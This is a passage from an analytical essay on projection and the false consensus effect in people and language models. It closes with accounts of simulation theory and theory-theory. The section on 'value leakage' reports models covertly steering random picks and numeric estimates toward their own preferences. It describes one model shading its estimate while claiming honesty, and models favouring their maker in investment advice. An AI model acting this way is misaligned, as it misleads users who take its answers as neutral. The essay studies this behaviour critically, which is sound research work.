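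A different prior would not rescue them. If what someone already knows is worth s observations, the justified gap becomes 1/(s + n + 1), and the uniform prior is the case where s is 2. A starting gap of 19.8 points fits an s of about 4, and 20 more observations should then have cut it to 4 points. Running the formula backwards gives the number of observations that would produce the change that actually occurred:

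1/0.1489 − 1/0.1976 ≈ 6.72 − 5.06 = 1.66

The students' gap shrank as if the 20 strangers together were worth fewer than two observations, with the student's own choice counting as one.

Some of this neglect has nothing to do with the self, because people make too little use of samples in general. Another 97 students imagined drawing 20 chips from an urn, all blue, and then estimated the share of blue chips in it. Their average estimate was 84 per cent, while the formula gives 95. Students made even less use of the samples of people. The 20 participants were also imaginary, and a student might well have doubted that all 20 would agree to wear a sign saying "Repent".

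In another experiment, Krueger and Clement showed 97 students an answer to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and said it came from one randomly drawn person. A student's own answer and a stranger's are each a sample of one, so they should have equal weight.

| Own answer | Stranger's answer | Justified estimate, uniform prior (%) | Students' estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | 75 | 71 |
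| Agree | Disagree | 50 | 59 |
| Disagree | Agree | 50 | 47 |
| Disagree | Disagree | 25 | 40 |

On average, the students' own answers moved their estimates by 21 points, and the stranger's answer moved them by less than 10. With a uniform prior, each answer should have moved the estimates by 25 points. The students therefore gave their own answers about the right weight and the stranger's far too little, although Krueger and Clement describe the bias as overuse of knowledge about oneself.

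This may be why warning people does so little good. Someone who learns that they project too much still hasn't learned anything about strangers. In the experiment with 40 statements, the researchers told some students about the bias and asked them to avoid it, and showed some the true percentage after each estimate. Without either kind of help, students who agreed with a statement gave estimates 12.7 points higher than those who disagreed. With both kinds, the gap was 9.1 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

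People expect others to project. The students guessed that a stranger who agreed with the statement would estimate 66 per cent, and that one who did not would estimate 48 per cent. They then left their own estimates almost unchanged.

### Starting from one's own view and adjusting

These numbers don't measure the mental process behind projection. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, proposed that people start from their own view and adjust it in small steps until it seems plausible for the other person. Because they stop at the first plausible answer, they tend to end up too close to their own view. In simulation theory, people also start from themselves, but someone could do so just because they believe that most people are alike.

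To test this, the researchers gave students private information and asked them to judge how things would seem to someone without it. In the first study, students heard an ambiguous voicemail in which a man recommended a comedian. Some had read that he loved the show, and others that he hated it, which made the message sarcastic. The students rated the message on a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic). Among students who judged what the man meant, ratings differed by 1.13 depending on what they had read. Among those who predicted how an uninformed listener would take the message, ratings differed by 0.61. The correct difference was zero, because the listener heard the same words either way. The students had adjusted about half as far as they should have.

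Adjusting in steps takes time, so people in a hurry should project more. In the second study, some students had three seconds to say whether the listener would hear sarcasm. They said yes for 66 per cent of the messages after reading the bad version of events and 28 per cent after reading the good one. Students told to take their time said yes for 50 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Hurried students also took longer to say that the listener would disagree with them than to say the listener would agree (1.01 seconds against 0.82).

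Effort seemed to help as well. In the third study, 61 people tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated how many people could tell them apart without being told. In an earlier test, 50 per cent could. The tasters guessed 65 per cent, or 54 per cent when the most accurate guess would win a $50 gift certificate.

This looks inconsistent with SPSP's claim that even large rewards do not seem to eliminate false consensus, but the two may be compatible. The claim is based on a television quiz in which contestants guessed how many audience members knew an answer. Contestants who knew it themselves guessed too high, although bad guesses cost them money. Every contestant played for prizes, so there is no unpaid group to compare them with, and the prizes may have reduced the effect without removing it. The cola tasters also knew exactly what the others had not been told, so they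 knew which way to adjust, whereas a person who likes brown bread has no such hint about a stranger.

That difference limits what these experiments can show about preferences. All three concern how something looks, sounds or tastes to another person, and each has a correct adjustment that follows from what the other person doesn't know. They support the idea that people start from their own perspective, but they don't establish that someone with unlimited time would work out a stranger's taste in bread.

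### Crackers and broccoli

Children seem to learn during their second year that other people can want different things. In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) offered 159 children aged about 14 or 18 months a bowl of crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli. 93 per cent preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods, showing delight at one and disgust at the other. She held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

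Among the 18-month-olds who gave the experimenter something, 73 per cent gave her the food she had liked. They did nearly as well when she liked broccoli (69 per cent) as when she liked crackers (76 per cent). The 14-month-olds mostly gave her crackers whichever food she had liked, including 87 per cent of those who had seen her like broccoli.

That last percentage is less reliable than it looks, because 68 per cent of the 14-month-olds never responded to the request, and more of them failed to respond when the experimenter liked broccoli. Judging from the percentages, only eight of the younger infants responded in that condition, and seven of them offered crackers. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some of those who didn't respond had noticed that the experimenter's taste conflicted with their own and did not know what to do about it. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) describe the wider evidence on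 children's understanding of preferences as conflicting.

The experimenter had just shown what she liked, so the experiment tests whether a child can override projection when there is evidence against it. We can learn less from it about guessing without evidence. If she had shown nothing and her tastes were like the children's, offering crackers would have been right roughly nine times in ten, and a child who knew the base rate would have made the same offer as a child who was projecting.

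### Similar and dissimilar strangers

The statistical defence applies only to people from the same population as the person guessing. A vegetarian's own diet is some evidence of what their classmates eat, but much weaker evidence of what people eat in a town on another continent. So a careful reasoner would project onto people like themselves and use other information, possibly a stereotype, for everyone else.

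*Inside the Mind Reader's Toolkit* (Ames, 2004) reports three studies that manipulated how similar people felt to the person they were judging. When people assumed at the start that they were generally similar to that person, they projected more and stereotyped less.

The finding has not held up well. Ishii and Takezawa (2017), in *Strategies for the inference of mental states*, repeated the research in four studies, and in all of them people projected regardless of how similar the other person seemed. Krueger and Clement report an earlier experiment that fits Ames's idea better, in which people projected too much onto the general population and their own gender, but not onto the other gender. That experiment asked for percentages in whole groups, while Ames was interested in judgments about a particular person, so the four replications are the more direct test. People evidently project onto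 strangers by default, but it is unclear when they stop.

### Does the defence cover a language model?

If a share p of people would choose A, a person drawn from that population chooses A with probability p, so their choice is evidence about p. A language model's choice is not a draw from the human population. If a developer had trained an assistant to recommend vegetarian food, it would do so with the same probability whether 10 or 90 per cent of people were vegetarian. That constant probability would cancel out of Bayes' rule, so the assistant's choice should not change its estimate of how many people are vegetarian.

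Even if a model suggests a vegetarian meal a thousand times, its choice is no more representative than if it had been asked once, because asking it repeatedly is like surveying the same person repeatedly.

A model also has far more evidence about other people than Krueger and Clement's students did. Take the model from the dinner example, which picks a vegetarian dish 90 per cent of the time, and suppose its training text contains information about diet worth only 1,000 people, 100 of them vegetarian. Even if one vegetarian choice by the model counted as a full human observation, the estimate would rise from 10 per cent to

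(100 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) ≈ 10.1 per cent

A model would be making a mistake if it put the user's chance of wanting vegetarian food at 90 per cent because of its own taste. The defence of projection does not justify that estimate.

The best counter-argument is that a model's tastes carry information about people because they came from human text. If most recipes and restaurant reviews favour meat, a model trained on them will probably choose meat too. Suppose a model's choice matches the human majority's on 80 per cent of questions. If it knows nothing else about a new question and assumes that most people would choose as it does, it should be right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent in the human example.

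But the text has already supplied that information once. Someone who forms an opinion by reading a poll can't then add themselves to the poll as another respondent. If the model's choice depends on human preferences only through the training text, then

P(p | text, choice) = P(p | text)

and a model that makes full use of the text gains nothing by consulting its own choice. The choice also inherits any bias in the text. If vegetarians write about food more than other people do, both the model's picture of the population and its own taste will lean towards vegetarian food.

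Projection could still help a model that cannot make full use of what it has read. A model might choose much as people do but be poor at stating how many of them would choose each option. Gemma's ratings and recommendations showed a similar mismatch in the flight experiments. Such a model's own choice would roughly summarize evidence that it could not otherwise access.

How well a model's preferences summarize the public's depends on how later training changed them. Developers reward caution and politeness, so a model's choices involving either may reflect the company's preferences more than the public's. Training has probably had less effect on how a model chooses between soups. The survey comparison between models and countries suggests that models' stated opinions, at least, can be unrepresentative.

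A false consensus gap would need a different explanation in models than in people. Two strangers who choose differently can disagree by up to 33 points about what everyone else wants and both be reasoning well. But models that have learned from largely the same text have largely the same evidence about people, so if they use it fully, they should give nearly the same estimate, even if one would choose the curry and another the steak.

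## Do language models assume that users share their preferences?

The evidence is thin and mostly indirect. Researchers have asked models how many people would make the same choice they did, looked for traces of the models' own values in their answers, and checked whether a model keeps to an opinion the researchers gave it. All three kinds of experiment have produced results that look like projection, but most of these results have another possible explanation.

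### Models in place of students

Choi, Hong and Kim ran what seems to be the first experiment designed to look for a false consensus effect in language models (*People will agree what I think*, 2024; published in Findings of NAACL, 2025). They knew of only one earlier attempt, in which researchers asked models medical questions and told them that most of their colleagues believed a certain answer. That design can show whether a model goes along with a majority, but not whether it expects the majority to agree with it.

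Choi and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, all now several generations old, on the four stories that Ross and colleagues had given to Stanford students in 1977. Each model played 40 undergraduates who differed only in name, gender and culture (Korean or European American).

The usual comparison between people who chose differently didn't work with the models because their choices hardly varied. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, every character made the same choice. For example, all 40 of GPT-4's characters wanted to write the term paper alone, and all 40 of Claude's refused to sign the release for the supermarket commercial.

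So the researchers assigned the model's choices. They showed it a story, asked for its decision, and wrote one of the two options into the conversation as if the model had just chosen it. They then asked what percentage of "your peers" would choose each option. They did this with both options for every character. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the average estimates after the two assigned choices, alongside the students' gap from 1977.

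| Choice | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the term paper alone | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Sign the release | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Pay the speeding fine | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Vote to cut back the space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 8.9 |

Each model showed the effect on three of the four stories, according to the researchers' statistical tests. The exceptions were the term paper for GPT-4 and Mixtral, and the speeding fine for Claude and Llama 2. These tests don't mean much because they treat the characters as 40 participants, when they are one model given 40 different names, with random sampling switched off. As a result, even Llama 2's one-point gap on the supermarket story counts as significant. The sizes of the gaps are more informative, and they range from zero to 40 points.

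In the original study, the students' false consensus gap on the space programme story was 8.9 points. GPT-4 and Llama 2 showed about twice as much false consensus as the students on that story, and Claude showed about the same amount. Choi and colleagues mistakenly give the human gap for this story as 17.2 points, which is the average over all four stories, and conclude that GPT-4 and Llama 2 reached or exceeded the human level.

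### "About 60 per cent agree with me"

Claude's answers about the term paper show why such a gap is hard to interpret. When its assigned choice was to write alone, Claude estimated that 60 per cent of its peers would write alone. When its assigned choice was the group paper, it estimated 40 per cent, leaving 60 per cent for the group paper. A model that knew nothing about students and always answered "about 60 per cent agree with me" would produce exactly these numbers. If r is the share of peers who supposedly agree, the gap is

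r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1

which is 20 points when r is 0.6. GPT-4's estimates for the space programme were also exactly 60 and 40.

Such a habit counts as a false consensus effect because the estimate depends on the choice. A person who knew only that choice and followed Bayes' rule would do much the same, but would estimate 67 per cent instead of 60. However, the habit applies equally to choices the model would never make, so it isn't evidence that a model's own preferences affect what it assumes about other people.

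On the supermarket story, the estimates followed the assigned choices rather than the models' own. Claude always refused to sign when it could decide for itself, but it estimated that 61 per cent of its peers would sign when it was assigned to sign, and 35.5 per cent when it was assigned to refuse. Mixtral also always refused on its own, and its estimates were 76 and 36 per cent. A model that projected its own dispositions should have given a low estimate both times, unless a choice that someone else wrote for it counts as one of its dispositions.

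The speeding fine is the clearest case against projection. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral contested it with all 40 characters. Even when their assigned choice was also to contest, they estimated that most of their peers would pay (60, 70 and 57 per cent), but only 46 per cent of the original students paid. The models therefore overestimated how many people would make the opposite choice to their own. Choi and colleagues suspect that safety training is responsible, because disputing a legal charge may look like something a model shouldn't attribute to people.

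In the other 12 combinations where a model had a usual choice, it estimated that 60 to 70 per cent of its peers would make the same choice. Projection and the habit would each produce this pattern.

### When the characters chose for themselves

In a footnote and an appendix, Choi and colleagues report a check in which the models chose freely instead of being assigned choices. It covers the four combinations of model and scenario in which the model's characters had disagreed with one another. GPT-4 and Llama 2 showed gaps of about 20 points on the space programme, while Mixtral on the term paper and Claude on the speeding fine showed gaps of one point or less. The researchers conclude that the effect also occurs when models choose freely, but it occurred in two of the four cases, and one of the other two compared 37 characters with only three.

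The check shows that the effect can appear when nobody has written the model's answer for it. It doesn't rule out the habit, because the estimates were 60 and 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 60.5 and 40 per cent for Llama 2. Nine of GPT-4's characters voted to cut back the space programme and 31 voted against. The characters differed only in name, gender and culture, so those details must have led to the different votes. They may also have changed who GPT-4 took the characters' peers to be, which is a new complication.

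In a further experiment, the estimates depended heavily on the text the model had just read. After the assigned choice, the researchers added a paragraph of reasons in the model's voice. When the paragraph gave reasons for having chosen the other option, the gap on the supermarket story reversed, from 25.5 points to −29.5 for Claude and from 40.5 to −33 for Mixtral. The models' estimates followed the later of the two contradictory statements about their own choice. A paragraph about unicorns at an ice cream party, which supports neither option, raised Llama 2's gap on the same story from 1 point to 37. These shifts suggest that the models had no stable belief about supermarket shoppers.

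Reasoning before the estimate reduced GPT-4's gap on the space programme from 20 points to 0.3. But when GPT-4 also had to reconsider its reasoning, its gap on the supermarket story rose from 8 points to about 25. It is unclear from these results whether reasoning makes a model project more or less.

The models were also playing people who show the false consensus effect themselves. In human data that Choi and colleagues cite, the gap on the supermarket story was 39 points among Korean students and 9 among American students. GPT-4's gap was 15.5 points when it played Koreans and 1 point when it played Americans, and Claude's gaps were 31 and 20. Llama 2 and Mixtral showed little difference. A model that plays a student well should reproduce the student's bias, so some of the models' false consensus may be accurate imitation.

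None of this is directly about users, because the models answered a question about an invented student's peers and had nobody in the conversation whose wishes they had to serve. At most, the experiment shows that a model's estimate of what people generally choose can move towards a choice the model seems to have just made. By extension, an assistant that has just recommended a hotel might overestimate how many travellers would like it, regardless of which hotel the assistant would have chosen for itself.

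### Values that leak into answers

A model's own values can also affect its answer even when it understands the user well. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for this in recent models in *Value Leakage*. They define value leakage as the model's values influencing its answer in a way that goes against what the user has said or implied they want. They call the leakage covert when a user who takes the model at its word would think the answer is unbiased.

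Their experiment on leisure activities comes closest to an assistant's ordinary work. They had models rate 100 things that a group of friends might do on a weekend in Los Angeles, from 0 for strong dislike to 100 for strong preference. In separate conversations, a user said the group was split between two of these activities and asked the model to pick one completely at random, ignoring any preferences. Over 10,000 pairings, the researchers correlated each activity's rating with how often the model picked it. Random picks would give a correlation near zero, but GPT-5.5's was 0.82.

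A source of randomness helped, but how much depended on the source. With a virtual coin, GPT-5.5's correlation fell to 0.14. With a clock that gave the time to the microsecond, it fell only to 0.53, because the model often looked at the time before deciding what the digits meant. Claude Opus 4.7 did this too. It had rated a climb up Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it decided that an even number meant the climb. In another, that rule would have sent the friends to the nightclub, so it used a different rule and chose the climb again. With maximum reasoning, the Claude Opus models showed no overall bias.

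This differs from projection because the model doesn't have to guess what these users want. They have asked for a random pick. A simple scoring rule separates the two problems. Let U(a) be how much the model thinks the user would like option a, V(a) how much the model itself favours it, and w the weight it gives to its own side:

score(a) = (1 − w) × U(a) + w × V(a)

Projection makes U wrong, while leakage means that w is above zero. Take the model from the dinner example, which favours vegetarian food, and suppose it correctly puts the chance of a vegetarian user at 10 per cent. To keep things simple, a dish is worth 1 to someone who prefers it and 0 to anyone else, and the model gives the vegetarian dish a V of 1 and the meat dish a V of 0. The scores are then

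meat: 0.9 × (1 − w)

vegetarian: 0.1 × (1 − w) + w

and the vegetarian dish wins once w exceeds 0.44. The user gets the same dinner that a projecting model would have suggested with w at zero.

When the model expects the user to be equally happy with either option, any weight w above zero determines its choice. The model expects this of the friends in Los Angeles and of almost anyone it knows very little about. GPT-5.5's high correlation is therefore compatible with a very small w, and it doesn't show that the model would override a preference the user had expressed. Betley and colleagues say that the biases they found are often small.

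The researchers also considered whether the models' preference ratings might express what the models think is good for people, since a model doesn't go to nightclubs itself. If so, the picks would be a case of attribution after all. When the models rated how good each activity would be for the user, those ratings usually explained the picks less well than the models' own preferences did. For instance, some controversial activities had high ratings for the user's welfare but low preference ratings, and the models rarely picked them. But the two sets of ratings were so similar overall that the researchers couldn't rule this explanation out.

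Attribution is harder to exclude in another of their experiments. Users asked for the most accurate possible estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet. An estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad one. The threshold was the model's median answer when nobody mentioned a bet, so about half of its answers should still have fallen on each side. The researchers measured

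bias = 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5)

and got about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which means that roughly 90 per cent of their answers helped the good cause. For GPT-5.6, the bias was 0.16, or 58 per cent of answers. In one run with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate step by step from 54 million to 36 million while insisting in its reasoning that it was being honest.

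In its reasoning about the giraffes, an open Qwen model wrote that the user wanted the money to go to the good cause. The user had not said so, though most people would want that. The model therefore attributed to the user the same preference it was acting on, which could be projection or just a sensible guess about people.

The size of the bias varied with the stakes of the bet. In one version, the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models still leaned towards the user, though less strongly, so part of the bias may be an attempt to please the user. In another version, the estimate decided only whether the two of them had to run 200 metres naked, and the bias was at or near its highest. If the models were steering towards the outcome they thought the user would prefer, they were attributing a preference to the user as well as acting on their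 own values.

The results about the models' makers are easier to interpret. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when a user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering investing in another company. They also cited evidence selectively. When asked for research relevant to a job offer, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making dull jobs more interesting in 50 per cent of its answers if the offer came from Anthropic and in 15 per cent if the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Both results can be explained without assuming that Claude thinks the user is attached to Anthropic. The GPT models showed no such bias in these two experiments.

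### Opinions that drift back

An assistant that represents someone with unusual opinions has to keep those opinions separate from its own, sometimes over a long conversation. Two groups of researchers have studied a related problem by having models talk to each other.

In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) gave two copies of a model an opinion each on one of 12 statements, such as that climate change is an important issue or that pizza is better than sushi. Opinions ranged from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Each copy started with a monologue arguing for its opinion, and the two then exchanged arguments for five rounds. After every round, they asked both copies for their current opinion, without keeping the question in the copies' memory.

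The opinions typically moved towards the same point on the scale within a round or two. To find out why, the researchers treated each shift as the sum of several pulls. In simplified form,

shift = α × (partner's opinion − current opinion) + β × (b − current opinion)

where b is a point that depends on the topic and the model. (The full version adds a pull towards agreeing with any statement and another towards the first speaker's opening position, and it lets each pull weaken over time.) For most of the six models, the pull towards b was the strongest, and b largely matched the opinion that the model gave when asked on its own.

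If β were 0.5 and b were 1.5 (invented values), two agents who both start at −2 on climate change would each move up by 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75 points in the first round, even though neither had challenged the other's opinion.

The location of b depends on training. Fine-tuning Mixtral on messages with a particular opinion about climate change, including misinformation, moved b towards that opinion, which better arguments on one side can't explain.

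Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a similar pull in larger groups of agents built on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They reminded each agent of its assigned opinion whenever it wrote a post, and measured opinions from the posts. When they included a pull towards an opinion specific to the language model and topic in their predictions of the group's average opinion, the error fell by up to 88 per cent.

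These experiments suggest that models have trouble maintaining opinions that differ from their own, which could plausibly lead them to attribute their own opinions to users. But the agents were in a debate, where they were allowed to change their minds, while a user's opinion doesn't change because their assistant has heard a good argument. Also, nobody asked the agents what another person believed. An agent might abandon its assigned view of vaccination and still correctly report that the person it represents holds that view.

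The meaning of b is also uncertain, because an agent that drifts towards the model's view of pizza may also be drifting towards the view most people express. The model's opinion on another of the 12 statements, about whether the earth is flat, is also the truth.

### Beliefs that the model does not share

A model can attribute a belief to someone without agreeing with it. If a user writes that they believe the earth is flat and then asks the model what they believe, the correct answer is that they believe the earth is flat. A model that explains the shape of the earth instead has failed to acknowledge the user's belief, but it isn't necessarily projecting, which would mean assuming that the user believes what it believes. It may have learned to correct any false statement, or have taken the question to be about the earth.

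Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*, tested whether models can predict how much populations underestimate others' willingness to contribute to climate action. In a survey of 125 countries, 69 per cent of people worldwide said they would give 1 per cent of their income to help address climate change, but people believed that only 43 per cent of others would. Powdthavee and Geiger gave four models information about each country, including the true share of people willing to give, and asked them to predict what share people there believed were willing.

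The gap between truth and belief averaged 28.7 points across countries. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted 27.3, and its predictions for individual countries correlated with the real gaps at 0.77. Llama 4 Maverick did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.67. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted gaps of 15.4 and 14.2 points, about half the real size. GPT-4o mini still had a correlation of 0.60, but Gemini's was only 0.15, which could be due to chance.

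The weaker models made less accurate predictions when they were given more information. GPT-4o mini's predictions were off by an average of 9 points when it was given only the name of the country, and by 13.8 points when it was also given the true share of willing people. The same information reduced Claude's error from 7.6 points to 5.4. GPT-4o mini and Gemini relied too heavily on the true share, so they overestimated how close people's beliefs were to the truth. The students in the voicemail experiment made a similar mistake about uninformed listeners.

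This may be the best evidence so far that models attribute what they know to people who don't know it, but a simpler explanation is that the models stayed too close to a number in the prompt. When Powdthavee and Geiger swapped high and low figures between countries, predictions from GPT-4o mini and Gemini became less accurate, as would happen if the models followed whatever figure was in the prompt.

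Claude's and Llama's results show that a model can predict that people hold a false belief even when the prompt contains the truth. But the models were predicting national averages, and all four were less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet use. If the same weakness affects how models treat individual users, their defaults will fit people in those countries worst.

### When a model chooses as most people do

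Models can also be surprisingly accurate about what people want. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,907 Americans and GPT-5.4 to read pairs of life stories and choose which life in each pair they would prefer for themselves. The stories were a few paragraphs long and varied in income, age at death, family, work and much else. GPT-5.4 answered before the human results were public, so it is unlikely to have learned them from its training text.

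Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same life 61 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between a person's choice and GPT-5.4's was 0.33, or 0.36 when the model reasoned first. GPT-5.4's choice was therefore a better guide than another person's to which life a stranger would choose.

Part of its advantage is consistency. When people saw the same pair again about four weeks later, their two choices correlated at only 0.49. Suppose someone answers from their real preference a share s of the time and at random otherwise. Both answers then come from the preference with probability s², so

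s = √0.49 = 0.70

and people in effect answered at random 30 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figure was 9 per cent without reasoning. The researchers calculated that a model with this much noise would have correlated with people at 0.38 if it had always known what the majority preferred. From the actual figure of 0.33 they estimate that GPT-5.4 followed the majority's preference in 86 per cent of pairs, or 92 per cent with reasoning. Both estimates are imprecise enough to be compatible with 100.

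The experiment can't show whether GPT-5.4 shares American tastes, because the instructions told it that it was an adult American. Its answers could express its own preferences, a prediction of what Americans prefer, or a portrayal of an American. Some of its choices also had little to do with the lives in the stories. Without reasoning, it was about five times as sensitive as people to which story came first, and in the opposite direction.

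If a model's own choices do resemble the majority's, they will usually match what it attributes to users, even if it never projects. Suppose that a model's own choice agrees with the majority's on 86 per cent of questions, and that it attributes preferences to users purely from base rates, which it gets right on 90 per cent of questions. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, its choices and its attributions will agree on

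0.86 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.10 ≈ 0.79

of questions. A researcher who found that a model attributed its own preference to users four times out of five might take this for strong projection, when it is what we would expect from a model that uses base rates and happens to have ordinary tastes. The influence can also run from people to the model, as when models that had read about other people's bets changed their own.

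The useful questions for testing projection are those where the model's choice differs from the majority's, because projection and the base rate then lead to opposite attributions. In this example, only 14 per cent of the questions are of this kind.

A model that correctly predicts what most people want can still be wrong about an individual user. Abdel Haq and colleagues repeated their analysis after giving GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. They then added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as money, work, risk and long life. Neither addition meaningfully improved the results. They estimate that, in an average pair of lives, about 20 per cent of people really prefer the less popular one. A model that attributes the majority's preference to everyone will be wrong about those people, whether it bases its answer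 on statistics about Americans or on its own preferences.

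## How do simulation theory and theory-theory explain mindreading?

Theory-theory and simulation theory give different accounts of how someone predicts what a stranger will do. Suppose that Ruth sees a man at a bus stop with no roof just as it begins to rain. A sign shows that his bus is due in five minutes, and there is a café behind him. Ruth predicts that he will stay at the stop. A theory-theorist would say that she inferred this from what she knows about how people think and act. A simulation theorist would say that she imagined being at the stop, wanting to get home, and found that she would stay.

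If Ruth is simulating, her own tastes can easily end up in the prediction because her own mind produces it, whereas if she is applying a theory, they matter only if the theory gives them a role. Supporters of both accounts have therefore used people's mistakes about one another, including projection, as evidence in their debate.

### A theory about minds

Theory-theorists believe that everyone has mostly unconscious knowledge of how mental states lead to one another and to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, last major revision 2017) gives two examples of principles this knowledge might include. Someone with working eyes who looks towards an object in good conditions will see it. Someone who wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about will decide to perform that action. Both principles hold only if nothing else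 interferes.

Ruth could reason that the man is facing the sign and so knows when the bus is due, that he wants to get home, and that he believes waiting will get him there. But he presumably also wants to stay dry and believes the café would keep him dry. The principle about decisions supports both the prediction that he will wait and the prediction that he will go to the café, so Ruth's theory must also include something about how people weigh competing desires.

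Theory-theorists disagree about where this knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argue that children acquire it as scientists do, by collecting evidence, forming hypotheses and revising them. Nativists argue that much of it is innate and that its core matures as a module, a part of the mind dedicated to representing mental states.

Simulation theory and theory-theory offer different explanations of a well-known experiment with young children. A puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and leaves, and his mother moves it to a cupboard. When asked where Maxi will look, five-year-olds say the box, but children between three and four say the cupboard. According to simulation theory, the younger children simulate Maxi without adjusting for what he doesn't know. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, reply that a half-learned theory would lead to the same answer.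 A child might know how beliefs cause actions but not yet how people form beliefs, and so assume everyone has the same beliefs they do.

Researchers disagree about the age at which children understand false beliefs. In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon found that 15-month-old infants looked longer when an actor reached for a toy somewhere she had no reason to think it was. Some researchers take this as evidence that infants already represent false beliefs, while others think they have a simpler skill.

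The psychologist Rebecca Saxe makes a better argument from development in *Against simulation* (2005). She points out that two-year-olds can reason correctly about desires that differ from their own, as in the broccoli experiment, but take at least another year to do the same with beliefs. Children have had both beliefs and desires all along, so if they only needed to use their own minds as a model, it is unclear why reasoning about beliefs should come so much later. Saxe concludes that they understand the concept of desire before the concept of belief. A simulation theorist could answer that beliefs are harder to pretend than desires, but would then have to explain why.

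Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman, two of the founders of simulation theory, objected that nobody had managed to state the laws of this supposed theory accurately, and that a small child could hardly have worked them out. Stich and Nichols reply that both points also apply to grammar. Linguists have no complete grammar of any language, yet children learn the grammar of their own language quickly and from different samples of speech. Nobody suggests that they do this by simulation.

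"Theory" has a very broad meaning in theory-theory. Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, include rules of thumb, typical cases and misinformation, and suggest that knowledge about minds may resemble knowledge of cooking more than knowledge of physics. People might store it as sentences or as connection strengths in a network. This breadth makes theory-theory difficult to refute. Showing that people don't use laws to predict each other, for example, would rule out only one version.

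(Psychologists often call mindreading itself "theory of mind". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* objects to the term because it assumes that theory-theory is right.)

### Three versions of simulation theory

Stich and Nichols explain simulation with an analogy to aeronautical engineering. An engineer can predict how a new plane will fly by calculating from aerodynamic theory or by testing a model in a wind tunnel. Someone who wants to predict another person already has a working model, their own mind. The main versions of simulation theory differ in how they say people use this model.

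According to Gordon, Ruth can imagine being the man at the bus stop, not just being there herself. She does this much as an actor becomes a character, so that "I" refers to him. To find out whether he believes that the bus is coming, she asks, from his point of view, whether it is coming. She doesn't have to examine her own mind or even use the concept of belief.

Peter Carruthers objects that this method may work for beliefs but is hard to extend to goals, intentions or fears. The same problem arises with tastes. Ruth can ask herself whether tea is nicer than coffee, but she will learn what the man prefers only if she already knows how to answer as he would.

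In Jane Heal's version of simulation theory, which she calls co-cognition, we understand another person by thinking through the same subject matter. If the man believes that the bus is due in five minutes and that walking home takes forty, Ruth can work out that the bus is quicker and attribute that conclusion to him. She doesn't need any principles about how people reason, because she can reason herself. Heal thinks we can know a priori, without experiments, that simulation has a substantial role in understanding others.

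Co-cognition covers only cases in which one thought is a reason for the next. If the man has taken a drug, Ruth can't work out how he feels by thinking about the bus. She needs information about the drug. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) call this limit unprincipled.

### Goldman's process, step by step

Goldman's version is the most explicit about what happens in the mind of the person making the prediction. Putting together the accounts by Stich and Nichols and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth would go through these steps:

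1. She considers what the man can see and credits him with the beliefs she would have in his place, such as that it is raining and that the bus is due in five minutes.
2. She has no information about what he likes, so she assumes that he shares her basic likings, for warmth and food for instance.
3. She forms pretended versions of these beliefs and desires, and sets aside any of her own that don't fit him. For example, she has just read on her phone that the bus is cancelled, which he can't know.
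4. She feeds the pretended beliefs and desires into her own decision-making system. The system runs offline, meaning that it is disconnected from the systems that control her movements, so she doesn't walk to the bus stop herself.
5. The system produces a pretended decision to wait.
6. She notices this state by introspection, a kind of inner observation, and classifies it as a decision.
7. She attributes the decision to the man.

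The sixth step is controversial. If people understand others by first observing their own minds, there could be people who can still observe their own minds but have lost the ability to understand others. Carruthers argues that no such people exist.

To explain someone's behaviour, Ruth would run the process in reverse. If the man had gone into the café, she would look for pretended beliefs and desires that would have made her do the same. Many different ones could, since he might be cold, hungry or avoiding someone. According to Goldman, people choose the explanation that seems most natural to them. Gordon similarly describes a "principle of least pretending", by which people depart from their own view of the world only when they have to.

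### When one's own mind leaks in

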